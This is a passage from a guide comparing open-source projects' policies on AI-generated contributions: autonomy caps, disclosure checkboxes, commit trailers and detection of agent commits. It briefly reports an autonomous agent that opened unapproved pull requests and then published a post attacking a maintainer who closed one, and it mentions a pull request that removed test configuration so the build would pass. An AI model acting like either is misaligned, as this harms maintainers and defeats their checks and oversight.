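Graphite's limit is roughly level 3, because at level 4 an AI tool edits files directly. But Graphite's rule matches VisiData's levels only loosely. A 30-line fix that consists of one carefully reviewed snippet follows Graphite's rule but is level 5 for VisiData, because AI wrote most of it. A 60-line snippet in a large handwritten patch is only level 3, yet it breaks Graphite's rule. Graphite's policy also doesn't limit the number of snippets, so a contributor could take it to allow ten snippets of 39 lines each.

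QEMU had a ban much like Servo's until December 2026. Its maintainers now accept AI-generated code under certain conditions, according to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026). They still exclude large changes, on which the community hasn't agreed. Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel*, had suggested in May that a limited permission might include mechanical changes, bug fixes of up to 20 lines, tests and documentation. On VisiData's scale, the new rule allows about level 5 for small changes and about level 1 for large ones.

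The maintainers of Chisel, a language for designing computer chips, let AI write the code if the contributor reviews it, understands it and can explain it. They forbid agents that "take action without human approval". uv's maintainers set the same limit. Rust's *AI POLICY* for the code-analysis tool rust-analyzer adapts uv's policy. It requires a person "who understands the work produced by AI", and the maintainers close pull requests that they believe an agent created autonomously.

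Policies like these contain two caps. The ban on unattended agents excludes only levels 9 and 10, but the demand for understanding is much stricter, because at level 6 the contributor already doesn't understand some of the code. Taken literally, Chisel's limit is therefore about 5, although the sentence about agents suggests 8. Maintainers who would accept a well-tested patch that its contributor only partly understands should leave out the word "understand".

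A few projects ask for much less. Gemini-voyager tells contributors, "You do not need to fully understand every line". Plate, a toolkit for building text editors, welcomes "AI/Vibe-Coded PRs" and addresses some of its instructions to agents. AI Contribution Policies, a website with four ready-made texts, offers one called "AI Allowed" that explicitly permits agents to submit work.

| Policy | What AI may do | Approximate VisiData cap |
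|---|---|---|
| stb | Nothing | 0 |
| Servo | Explain and suggest, but not produce any submitted content | 1 |
| Graphite | Complete single lines and write short snippets | 3 |
| QEMU, since December 2026 | Write small changes | 5 for small changes, 1 for large ones |
| Chisel, rust-analyzer, uv | Write everything, if a person understands it | 5, or 8 going only by the ban on agents |
| gemini-voyager | Write everything, with less human understanding | 6 to 8 |
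| Plate, "AI Allowed" | Write everything, and agents may take part | Up to 10 |

### How many projects choose each kind of rule

The September 2026 study by Hora and colleagues has the most detailed count. They searched GitHub's 2,000 most-starred active repositories for rules in dedicated AI policy files, contribution guides and agent instruction files. After they read the matches and removed false ones, 245 remained. They then added 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel, LLVM and Zig, for a total of 281.

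The three researchers each classified a third of the policies by hand. As a check, two of them independently answered six questions about each of 30 policies and agreed on 162 of the 180 answers, or 90 percent.

Of the policies, 83.3 percent permit or encourage AI in code, and 14.9 percent, or 42 policies, forbid it. Only 15 forbid AI for every kind of contribution. A larger group, 67.3 percent, require a high level of human involvement, while six policies ask for a medium level and three for a low one. The remaining 30 percent or so don't address human involvement.

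"High" here can include both a project that expects contributors to understand every line and one that accepts a quick test, so the figure doesn't show how much attention these projects expect.

In the team's earlier study of 118 policies, 78 percent were permissive. The later sample includes less popular projects, so the rise to 83.3 percent doesn't necessarily mean that individual projects have relaxed their rules.

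### Does the rule cover every kind of AI contribution?

A clearly written rule can still omit the case that causes trouble. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, distinguish four modes of AI contribution, which make a useful checklist:

- AI-assisted human contribution: a person uses AI as a writing aid and remains responsible.
- AI-generated contribution: AI produces substantial content, and a person reviews and submits it.
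- Semi-autonomous agent contribution: an agent works through many steps, and a person decides whether to submit the result.
- Autonomous agent contribution: an agent opens issues or pull requests, or comments, without a person meaningfully approving each action.

The modes don't form a scale because they overlap. For example, a patch from a semi-autonomous agent is also AI-generated. Maintainers should still be able to find, for each mode, the sentence in their draft that permits or forbids it.

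Two Python projects found out in February 2026 whether their policies passed this check. An agent running on OpenClaw, under the account name crabby-rathbun, opened two pull requests that nobody had vouched for. It opened the first on 9 February at matplotlib, a charting library, and the second two or three days later at SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics.

matplotlib's policy covered the case. Its maintainers prohibited external AI tools, such as bots and agents, from "directly interacting with the project", and they specified that this included opening issues and pull requests and posting comments. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the pull request under this rule on 11 February. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name.

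SymPy's policy was a few weeks old and required contributors to understand and defend their code. Jason Moore had drafted it in January after a long mailing-list discussion of poor AI-generated pull requests. After the incident, a message on the list pointed out that the policy assumed "that a human is operating and is responsible for the contribution". SymPy rejected the pull request anyway, but the policy didn't cover an agent that no person was operating or responsible for.

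Manita proposed an amendment on 13 February. The project closed it unmerged in March, and a related issue was still open on 7 May.

| Mode | matplotlib | SymPy, February 2026 | Graphite | Chisel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | Allowed with understanding | Allowed with understanding | Allowed within limits | Allowed with understanding |
| AI-generated | Allowed with understanding | Allowed with understanding | Short snippets only | Allowed with understanding |
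| Semi-autonomous agent | Allowed if the person opens the pull request | Allowed with understanding | Forbidden | Allowed with understanding |
| Autonomous agent | Forbidden | Not covered | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The matplotlib entry for semi-autonomous agents follows from the word "directly". An agent that opens a pull request is interacting directly with the project even if its user approved the pull request first, so a careful contributor would open the pull request herself.

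matplotlib's rule didn't prevent the agent from submitting, and SymPy managed to reject the pull request without one. But explicit wording saves the maintainers a debate about what the policy was meant to cover.

### Words such as "substantial"

Many policies depend on an amount of AI use that they don't define. The maintainers of pdfcpu, a PDF tool, refuse work "created substantially by AI tools", and webpack's maintainers encourage disclosure of "significant AI assistance". A contributor who had a chatbot write a third of her patch can't tell whether either phrase applies.

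The game engine Godot is an exception. Hora and colleagues quote its definition of "substantial code", which depends on the amount and complexity of the code, the contributor's experience with Godot, the part of the codebase and the risk of merging. Godot's maintainers presume anything under 15 lines is trivial unless someone shows otherwise.

Counting lines is a quick way to classify most small changes, and the other factors let a maintainer object to a ten-line change in a dangerous place. But newcomers can't easily judge the risk of merging a change into a codebase they hardly know. The definition is also slightly unclear about changes of exactly 15 lines, because it first describes changes of "15 lines or less" as generally trivial and then applies the presumption only below 15.

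A line limit should also fit its purpose. Godot's maintainers justify theirs partly by their belief that such short changes can't be copyrighted. Bonzini's proposal restricted AI to work that QEMU could easily remove if a copyright problem emerged years later, though he also wanted to limit reviewers' workload. A project that cares only about review time would do better to limit the size of every pull request, because 500 handwritten lines also take time to read.

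### Limits on tools and limits on conduct

Graphite limits tools by banning agents, while webpack's maintainers limit how people use them. People can use "whatever tools they would like" on webpack as long as they read and review all AI output before asking anyone else to.

A limit on tools is easy to follow because contributors know whether they used an agent. But it excludes people who use agents carefully, and it can go out of date when a product changes, such as when GitHub Copilot grew from autocomplete into an agent. The *AI policy* of BeeWare, a set of Python tools for building apps, avoids the second problem by defining AI tools by what they do, so it applies to autonomous or semi-autonomous behaviour whatever the product is called.

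A rule that limits conduct needs precise verbs. Chisel's maintainers cite GitHub's @claude agent as an example of an agent that acts without approval. But a person starts that agent by mentioning it in a comment, so a contributor could argue that the mention was an approval. The maintainers presumably mean that someone must approve whatever the agent posts. Autoware's wording is clearer: "a human reviews every item before it is posted".

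Another of the ready-made texts, AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), takes this approach further. Maintainers who adopt it promise not to ask what tools contributors use on their own computers, and they forbid notes about AI use. In return, contributors must write and post every issue, description and comment themselves and be able to explain their code line by line.

However, the same text lets maintainers close anything they believe to be AI-generated. A contributor who privately had AI write a patch could understand all of it, meet every other requirement, and still have it rejected because she used AI.

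### Code, issues and comments

Of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues studied, 98.2 percent address code, but only 42.3 percent address communication and 31.3 percent address issues, bugs and security. About twice as many policies forbid AI in comments and discussions (27.8 percent of the total) as permit it (13.9 percent).

A cap on code does not reduce the work of handling issues, as QEMU's experience shows. Its bug reports rose sharply from about March 2026, while its ban on AI-generated patches was in force. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) describes one person who opened 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. Another report ran to nearly 4,000 words and still needed a specialist to decide whether the bug was serious. In June the maintainers moved security reports into the ordinary bug tracker because the volunteer who handled them by email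 could no longer keep up.

A complete ban on AI in bug reports would exclude some useful reports, though. Bennée writes that AI-written reports usually include a test case and a command that reproduces the problem, which is what developers want. QEMU's new rule is a compromise that, according to OpenNET, requires people to write and send their own issues and messages but lets them quote the output of automated bug-finding tools and have AI correct their grammar.

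The new policy for Rust's main repository also covers more than code. It applies to people who post issues they found with AI or who quote AI in comments (Nelson, 2026, *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*). Nelson wrote the policy partly because people were mechanically copying text between reviewers and a chatbot. A project can cover all this in one sentence, as a sample policy from Scientific Python does when it extends its limits to issues, comments and security reports.

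Projects disagree most about language help. Graphite's maintainers prefer imperfect English to AI-written text. The *AI Policy* of Home Assistant, a home-automation project, allows AI for translation and grammar but not for answering maintainers' questions. Home Assistant's approach seems better, because maintainers ask questions partly to find out whether the contributor understands the change. They can still tell that from a translated answer, but not from a generated one.

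### Invited bots and other exceptions

A ban on all automated activity would also exclude bots that the maintainers installed. matplotlib's rule avoids this with the word "external". The maintainers of stac-utils, a group of tools for cataloguing satellite data, ban agents that act without approval and automated reviewers that publish comments nobody has checked. They allow a review tool if people choose to use it and a person stays involved. Home Assistant's maintainers use AI reviewers too, and tell contributors to say so if a bot's comment is wrong.

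Other exceptions depend on a maintainer's judgement. Bonzini's proposal would have let a single maintainer agree to a larger AI-generated change. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, replied that this made sense if the limit was meant to protect maintainers' time, since a maintainer could choose to take on the extra work. But if the aim was to contain the damage from copied code, the whole project would bear the risk, so the limit should be the same everywhere.

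Michael Tsirkin suggested that a maintainer could recognise code too specific to QEMU to have been copied from elsewhere. Bonzini gave the example of updating existing code when a related part of the Linux kernel changes, where a person has already settled the design. Both cases are reasonable, but Maydell offers a good test for any exception, which is whether the person who grants it will also bear the consequences.

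### What first versions leave out

Hora and colleagues also followed 92 dedicated AI policy files from the 10,000 most popular repositories. Maintainers had created 84 of them in 2026 and had revised 51 percent of the 92 by the time of the study. Among the revised files, the median length grew from 45 lines to 50.

Only 31 of the 196 commit messages clearly explain the change, but they give some idea of what was missing:

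| Reason for the change | Commits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better quality controls | 8 | Require proof that the change works |
| Clearer disclosure | 7 | Ask for the tool's name in issues |
| Human accountability | 5 | Make human communication mandatory |
| Visibility | 5 | Move the rule to its own file |
| Less AI use | 3 | Forbid agents from interacting with the repository |
| Wider scope | 3 | Cover AI-written reviews |

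A check against the four modes and the different kinds of contribution would have caught several of these. The visibility changes show that a rule is of little use if contributors don't see it before they start work.

Other revisions change the cap itself, though not always in the same direction. The maintainers of NetBox, a tool for documenting networks, removed a ban on AI-generated pull requests and added guidance for agents. Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Libreboot, a project that makes replacement start-up software for computers, dropped its total ban and adopted a policy of reducing AI-generated code, with exceptions when necessary.

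Meilisearch, a search engine, instead tightened its rule. Its maintainers still accepted disclosed AI use in August 2026, but by November they refused all AI-generated content from outside contributors. QGIS, a mapping program, may follow, since nyalldawson's *Add QEP428* proposed changing its policy to a strict ban. Godot's June 2026 policy change came after years of growing review work. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) adds that reviewers find it demoralising when their feedback goes to a machine rather than to a possible future maintainer.

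When changes are this frequent, a rule should include a review date. QEMU's original ban included only a note that it "may evolve as AI tools mature". Bonzini proposed relaxing it in May 2026, and the new rule followed in December. A fixed date would make sure that the maintainers discuss the rule even if nobody brings it up.

### A model clause

The following clause, written for this reference, suits a project that accepts AI-written code but wants a person to check everything before a maintainer sees it:

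> We accept a contribution only if a person who will answer for it has first read all of it, tried out any code in it and approved sending it. That person may use any tools. Contributions include pull requests, issues, comments and reviews. The bots listed in BOTS.md may post without approval, but only for the jobs listed there. We will review this rule by 1 June 2027.

- "We accept a contribution only if": the condition applies to the contribution and doesn't assume that a person sent it. SymPy's policy made that assumption, so it didn't cover crabby-rathbun.
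- "a person who will answer for it": maintainers need someone who can explain the change and deal with their questions.
- "has first": the check has to happen before submission. Otherwise a contributor could treat the maintainer's review as the human check.
- "read all of it": together with the trial, this is step 0 on the four-step scale of human checking, and about level 6 on VisiData's. A project that wants level 5 can add "and understood", and one that accepts a skim can write "looked through it" instead.
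- "tried out any code in it": the contributor may discover a failure that the agent's summary omits. For a one-line comment, there is nothing to try.
- "approved sending it": the approval is for each item. Telling an agent to spend the night fixing bugs doesn't approve the twelve pull requests it has ready by morning.
- "may use any tools": the maintainers don't need to keep a list of products up to date. A project that worries about copyright should leave this sentence out.
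- "pull requests, issues, comments and reviews": an agent that can't submit code may still open 120 issues.
- "The bots listed in BOTS.md": a public list shows contributors which bots the maintainers have invited. Naming each bot's job means that one invited to update libraries can't start reviewing code as well.
- "by 1 June 2027": this gives a rule adopted in December 2026 about six months. If the maintainers decide to keep it unchanged, they should still set a new date.

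## Asking contributors to state the level

Maintainers can't tell from a patch whether anyone read it before submitting it, so a project with a cap has to ask. Many projects already ask about AI use, but few ask how autonomously the AI worked. Of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues surveyed, 48.8 percent require contributors to disclose AI use, 4.6 percent explicitly don't require it, and the rest don't mention disclosure.

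The policies that specify what to disclose contain 122 such requirements. Of these, 46 percent are for a description of how the contributor used AI, and 32.8 percent are for the agent's name. Only 16 requirements (13 percent) concern the extent of AI use, so at most 16 of the 281 policies explicitly ask for it. No category in the survey covers whether a person read the code, although a contributor may mention that in a description.

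### A question in the pull request

The simplest way to ask is with a question in the pull request template, the text that appears in the description box when someone opens a pull request. VisiData's maintainer asks for a level there. Reviewers see the description before the code, and it is also the most common place for disclosure. It accounts for 64.7 percent of the locations named in policies, compared with 26.7 percent for commit messages.

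Maintainers have to decide how much AI use should require a contributor to state the level. Coder, which makes software for running development environments, applies its *AI Contribution Guidelines* only when AI is the "primary author", meaning it generated most of the pull request. The contributor must then disclose this in the description, test the change by hand and attach evidence, such as a screenshot or terminal output.

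This threshold measures how much of the code AI wrote. In a 200-line pull request, a contributor doesn't have to disclose 90 lines written by an agent, even if nobody read them, but she does have to disclose 110, even if she studied every one. A reviewer can learn more about autonomy from the evidence of testing than from the disclosure, though an agent can produce terminal output too.

Linebender, a group of graphics projects written in Rust, sets a much lower threshold for disclosure. Contributors may accept single-line completions without disclosing them, but once a suggestion contains several semicolons, which in Rust usually means several statements, they should treat it as AI-written code. They must also disclose code they wrote themselves from an AI's plan. The rule covers nearly everything that could matter, but it also produces many disclosures that call for no action.

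### Drupal's checkboxes

Drupal, a system for building websites, has four checkboxes for AI use. Pol, in *Create GitLab merge request template for official AI projects*, proposes adding AI declarations to the template for merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests, and includes the wording of all four:

| Checkbox | Who produced the work | What a person did |
|---|---|---|
| AI Assisted Issue | AI helped to generate the issue | Reviewed and refined it |
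| AI Assisted Code | Mainly a person, with autocomplete or some AI-generated parts | Fully supervised the AI |
| AI Generated Code | Mainly AI, with human guidance | Reviewed, tested and refined it |
| Vibe Coded | AI | Only tested whether it works |

The "AI Generated Code" and "Vibe Coded" boxes are useful for a cap because they separate AI code that someone reviewed from AI code that someone only ran. A project could accept the first and refuse the second without inventing its own scale. On the four-step scale of human checking, "AI Generated Code" is roughly step 0, and "Vibe Coded" falls between step 1 (a skim with a trial) and step 2 (a look at the test results).

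Some contributions don't fit any box. Someone who writes most of a patch herself and pastes in an AI-written function she hasn't read can't honestly claim full supervision, but AI didn't write most of the code. A patch that an agent wrote unattended and nobody tested doesn't even qualify as "Vibe Coded". There is also no box for work done without AI, so a contributor who leaves all four boxes empty may have used no AI or may have skipped the question.

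*Disclosure Checkboxes*, an unofficial Drupal guide, describes the review contributors can expect for each box. "AI Assisted Code" gets a normal review, and "AI Generated Code" gets more testing and perhaps some questions. "Vibe Coded" work gets questions about every line and will probably be rejected if the contributor can't answer them. But the guide defines "Vibe Coded" as minimal human review and doesn't mention the functional test, so two contributors could tick the same box when only one of them has run the code.

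### Commit trailers at OpenInfra and in the Linux kernel

A commit trailer is a machine-readable, labelled line at the end of a commit message. It stays in the project's history after the merge, whereas a pull request description may not. In a 2025 debate among Linux developers reported by LWN, a Linux news site, Jakub Kicinski argued that information about tools matters only during review. Kees Cook also wanted to keep it out of the trailers at first, but came to accept that recording it there would help if someone later had to find every patch made with a particular tool.

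The OpenInfra Foundation, which oversees the cloud software OpenStack, has approved two trailers. It took "Generated-By" from the Apache Software Foundation and later added "Assisted-By" to recognise that AI helps developers in many different ways. Since a revision in September 2026, the foundation has recommended "Assisted-By" for all new work, though it still allows "Generated-By". "Assisted-By" now covers both a function that AI completed and a patch that an agent wrote from start to finish, even though the two names suggest a distinction between code that AI wrote and code that it helped with.

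OpenInfra partly fills this gap by asking contributors to explain in prose how much of the change came from the tool and to add any prompts or background that reviewers need. A separate "Signed-Off-By" trailer identifies the person who takes responsibility. The policy also requires that person to understand the work, but neither trailer shows whether they do.

The Linux kernel's trailer originally named the agent and the model version, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus", followed by any specialised analysis tools. On 1 July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model. He complained that the kernel's history had become free advertising for AI companies, and he saw no use for the details. Theodore Ts'o, quoted by Chehab (2026) on the kernel mailing list, gave the further reason that some developers use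 unreleased products whose names may not be public. The kernel developers then dropped the requirement to name the model.

Reviewers lost little information about autonomy as a result, since the same model can finish a line for one person and write a whole patch unsupervised for another. Several developers wanted the trailer to describe how the model was used instead. Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, reported that it is easy to teach an agent to write "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". Another developer's examples, which Brauner quoted in a reply, ranged from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". A reviewer would learn a lot from the last example, but few contributors would volunteer it.

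By October, the tag's future was in doubt. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), the tag appeared on about 10 percent of the 18,533 non-merge commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate, but developers believed that actual AI use was much higher. Some contributors didn't know about the requirement and others deliberately ignored it, so Sasha Levin proposed removing it. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, but they would rather read this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches.

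Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, presented the removal as done on 15 October. Linuxiac noted a day later that prominent maintainers supported the change but that it hadn't yet been merged, so the written rule then still required "Assisted-by: LLM".

### Separate accounts for bots

Some people run their agents under separate accounts, as VisiData's owner does with Claude Code. A separate account shows readers which commits and comments came from the agent, but not whether its owner approved them, because a supervised agent and an unattended one may use the same kind of account.

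Coder's maintainers instead require every pull request to come from an account linked to a person. This gives them someone to hold responsible, but makes an agent that posts through its owner's account harder to spot. A project can get most of both benefits by letting agents commit and comment under their own accounts while a person opens the pull request.

The maintainers of Terraform, a tool for setting up servers, ask anyone who submits through an agent, and the agent itself, to disclose this in the title. The stated reason, in the policy quoted by Hora and Robbes, is "expedited processing", which could mean a faster review or a faster rejection.

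The table compares two contributors who submit the same agent-written patch. One has read every line, while the other has run the program to check that it works but hasn't looked at the code.

| Instrument | She read every line | She only ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Coder's disclosure | AI is the primary author | The same |
| Drupal's checkboxes | AI Generated Code | Vibe Coded |
| OpenInfra's trailer | Assisted-By | The same |
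| Linux kernel's trailer | Assisted-by: LLM | The same |
| Separate bot account | The agent made the commits | The same |

Only Drupal's checkboxes separate the two. A project that copies one of the other instruments can find out that AI was involved, but it can't apply a cap based on human checking.

### How often contributors disclose

Contributors disclose AI use far less often than they use it. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of pull requests in 19 projects from January to September 2026. Among eight established scientific Python projects, the median disclosure rate was 4.56 percent of pull requests, although all eight ask for disclosure in their templates. Among 11 quantum-computing projects, only three of which ask, the median was 0.43 percent. In the team's separate survey, 715 of 917 people who work with quantum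 software (78 percent) said they used AI for quantum tasks. That is a share of people rather than pull requests, so it isn't directly comparable with the disclosure rates, but the gap is very large.

The comparison between the groups doesn't show that asking works, because the projects differ in many other ways. One person who discloses often can also distort a project's rate. In one project, a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use. Hora and colleagues do cite an analysis of 385 AI policies that found more disclosure after projects adopted a policy.

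Raskin and colleagues checked whether contributors disclosed AI use in 1,779 pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. Contributors disclosed it at the start in 13.9 percent, only after a maintainer asked in another 1.6 percent, and never in the remaining 84.5 percent. Some who never disclosed may not have used AI, since the slop label reflects a maintainer's judgement, and not every project required disclosure. Still, maintainers can't count on the contributors of the worst submissions to disclose AI use.

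None of these studies measures how accurately people report a level, so that accuracy is unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to compare declared levels with records of what contributors did, such as how long they had the changed lines open.

### How reviewers react

Contributors may keep quiet about using AI because they expect worse treatment. The most direct evidence on code review comes from *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026). In October and November 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether the commit message said the author had used AI, and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer.

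The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the author's competence. The estimated change was −0.034 on a standardised scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.061. A senior title raised the ratings by 0.178, although the code was identical.

Earlier studies did find a penalty. Butler and colleagues describe one study at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers as 9 percent less competent if they had used AI. Nearly all of the difference came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, 97.8 percent of the participants used AI to write code, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. But some of the Microsoft participants may not have noticed the label, and they were reviewing supposed colleagues rather than strangers with new accounts.

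Open-source maintainers may be less forgiving of disclosed agent use. In the study of infrastructure files described earlier, maintainers merged pull requests less often when contributors disclosed using an agent than when they used one without disclosing it. Disclosure may have put reviewers off, or contributors may disclose an agent more often when it did more of the work.

The Microsoft result is also awkward for supporters of disclosure. If the label made reviewers more careful, they should have found more to comment on, but the number of comments didn't change either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a field study of 224 organisations, finds that by June 2026 human reviewers left 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on pull requests with traces of AI as they had on all pull requests in early 2024. For pull requests without such traces,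 the figure was 46 percent. Longer pull requests could explain part of the drop, but there is no sign that reviewers look harder when AI is involved. A bare "used AI" label seems to do little unless the maintainers also decide what reviewers should do about it.

### The case against asking

The main objection to such rules is that they penalise honest people, as de Icaza said after Godot rejected his fix. Brauner would prefer to abolish the kernel's disclosure requirement because most people other than core contributors don't disclose. Any penalty therefore falls mainly on people the project already trusts.

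Maintainers can reduce this problem by promising not to hold a permitted level against anyone. OpenInfra tells reviewers that the label is context and "not grounds for rejection". The maintainers of Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, do not penalize AI use but reject pull requests when they suspect that someone has hidden it. This gives contributors a reason to be honest, but it also means that maintainers occasionally reject an honest contributor's pull request.

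Others, like ClickHouse's maintainers, see AI as an ordinary tool that contributors need not disclose. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, made a similar argument in October when he rejected limits on AI tools. He sarcastically suggested banning compilers so that developers would have to prove they understand their programs. He cares whether developers understand what they are doing.

The compiler comparison is weak for code review. Maintainers review the source code that goes into a compiler rather than its output. An agent's output is the source code, and the maintainer may be the first person to read it. But Torvalds is right that you can tell little about competence from the tool's name. His standard is a good reason to ask contributors what they understand and have checked instead of which product they used.

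The "Human Responsible" template from AI Contribution Policies goes furthest and forbids notes about AI, because "disclosure does not make an unacceptable contribution acceptable". It warns that maintainers may automatically close a submission that discloses AI use, so a contributor used to Deno's rules could have a good patch closed for including the disclosure that Deno requires. The template spares people from describing their private working habits, but maintainers who adopt it can't use declared levels and have to judge from the code and the contributor's answers.

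*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of agent instruction files, found that 7.4 percent of the files with rules about commit messages prohibit AI attribution and 3.5 percent require it. For pull request descriptions, more files require disclosure (about 6 percent) than prohibit it (1.9 percent). Some maintainers apparently want to know about AI use during review but don't want product names in their commit history.

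The reply to all these objections is that reviewers use the information. In a July 2026 discussion of the tag, one kernel maintainer reported relying on it to decide how to review a patch and how urgently. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, argued in the same discussion for keeping the tag because AI-assisted patches need a different kind of evaluation, though he later supported its removal. Linebender's maintainers have found that people overestimate how well they understand an agent's code when the agent took most of the initiative, so they review human-written code less closely than AI-written code that a person has read.

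A declared level serves this purpose better than a yes-or-no label, and it is fairer to honest contributors. It lets someone who studied every line distinguish herself from someone who studied none, which "Assisted-by: LLM" doesn't. If a contributor declares that she checked little, reviewers can act on that immediately. They shouldn't relax when a declaration is missing, because most contributors declare nothing whether or not they used AI. Linebender asks people not to declare that a pull request is free of AI, because nobody can verify it.

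### A sample template field

The following field, written for this reference, uses the four-step scale of human checking and fits the model clause in the previous section. Step 2 now also includes people who ran the program without looking at the code.

> **How did a person check this change before submission?** If you checked some parts less than others, choose the highest number that applies to any part.
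>
> - [ ] 0: Read every changed line and tried out the change
> - [ ] 1: Skimmed the changes and tried them out
> - [ ] 2: Looked only at the test results, or at whether it worked
> - [ ] 3: Nobody checked it
>
> **What did AI do?** Write "nothing" if you didn't use it.
>
> **How did you try out the change, and what happened?**
>
> **Is there anything in the change that you can't explain?**
>
> We accept only level 0. If you are at another level, please finish checking before you submit. We won't reject a level 0 change for being written by AI.

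The list includes levels above the cap so that everyone can answer truthfully. If level 0 were the only box, a contributor who had skimmed the code would have to leave it empty or tick it falsely. An unattended agent that fills in the form can truthfully choose level 3, which lets the maintainers close the pull request without reading the code. Contributors who didn't use AI answer the same question, because an unread patch from a colleague is no better than an unread patch from an agent.

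A contributor who used a coding agent to fix the empty-file crash might fill it in like this:

> **How did a person check this change before submission?** 0
>
> **What did AI do?** I picked the issue. A coding agent found the faulty function and wrote the fix and the test. I rewrote the error handling.
>
> **How did you try out the change, and what happened?** I opened an empty file. The old version crashed and the new one shows an empty table. The new test fails if I remove the fix.
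>
> **Is there anything in the change that you can't explain?** The agent also changed a function that expects at least one column. I can see that the change works, but I don't know why the function needed a column.

The last answer gives the reviewer a place to start, and he may know the reason if he wrote the function. The entry doesn't name the model. A project that wants a permanent record could also ask for a commit trailer in Ryabitsev's style, such as "Assisted-by: LLM [codegen, tests]", and leave the level in the pull request, where the reviewer needs it.

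## Enforcing the limit on outside contributions

A finished patch doesn't show how its contributor made it, and most contributors don't declare the autonomy level they used. A maintainer who wants to enforce a cap therefore has to infer the level from signs, and will sometimes be wrong.

*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits carried no trace of an agent, so the evidence didn't show who was right.

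### What the signs reveal

Many agents write longer commit messages than people do. Horikawa and colleagues compared commits from 1,226 repositories and found that a typical message by the agent Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for a typical human message. They then removed the co-author lines and other signatures that identify agents, and trained software to recognise agents' commits without them.

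Given one random agent commit and one random human commit, the best detector rated the agent's as more suspicious about 86 percent of the time. It caught half of the agent commits in the test, but only a third of the commits it flagged were by agents. Agents had written only 5.9 percent of the commits, so even a small error rate on human commits produced many false alarms. Some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct, because the researchers counted a commit as human if it carried no recognised sign of AI.

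The detector succeeded mostly by using the length of the commit message and the size of the change. One detector's score fell from 79 percent to 54 percent when Claude Code's commits were compared with human commits of similar size from the same repository and month. Guessing would score 50 percent. A recent language model judged a sample of commits about as well as the specialised detectors did. A contributor can avoid detection by telling the agent to write short messages, and a person who explains her work at length is more likely to be mistaken for an agent.

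*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a much better result, a score of 97.2 percent on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But the software only had to identify which of five agents had submitted a pull request. Maintainers have the harder problem of telling agents from people.

Even a perfect agent detector couldn't enforce most caps. uv, VisiData and Chisel all accept an agent's code if a person has checked it, and the detector wouldn't show whether anyone has. tldraw's *Stay away from my trash* similarly objects that recognising AI code isn't the issue when the project's own team writes code with AI.

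Submission speed is a better sign of how much attention a human gave the changes. Nobody can read and try out twelve changes in ten minutes. But a contributor may prepare twelve fixes over a week and submit them all on Sunday evening, so the maintainer should also check the commit dates. Size is less useful for recognising slop, because the pull requests that maintainers marked as slop in the study by Raskin and colleagues were typically small, with a median of one commit, two changed files and 37 changed lines.

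Maintainers can easily check an account's history, but they learn little from it about a particular change. A new account may belong to an agent or to a student making her first contribution, and the owner of an old account may have started running an unattended agent last week.

A contributor's inability to explain a change is the most relevant sign that it exceeded the cap, at least if the cap requires understanding. Explanations aren't conclusive, because a contributor can paste the maintainer's question into a chatbot and paste back a good answer, and an honest beginner may struggle to explain in English a fix that she understands. No published study seems to measure how often maintainers misjudge contributions when they rely on speed, account history or explanations.

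The change itself sometimes contains better evidence. If it doesn't compile, the contributor probably didn't try it out, though it may have worked on her computer and failed on the project's. Raskin and colleagues found one pull request that removed a project's automatic test configuration so that the build would pass. A careful person probably wouldn't submit that, but the maintainer can refuse it without knowing who wrote it.

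### Out of 24 flagged, 8 innocent

Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests, of which 20 break its cap. A check based on the signs above catches 80 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 80. It therefore catches 16 that break the cap and misses the other 4. It also flags 8 that are within the cap, which is a third of the 24 it flags.

The share of innocent people among those flagged depends heavily on how common violations are. The table uses the same check throughout.

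| Pull requests that break the cap, out of 100 | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 11% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 9.5 | 70% |

In general, if *b* is the share of pull requests that break the cap, *c* the share of those that the check catches, and *f* the share of innocent ones that it flags, the innocent share of those flagged is

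f × (1 − b) / (c × b + f × (1 − b)).

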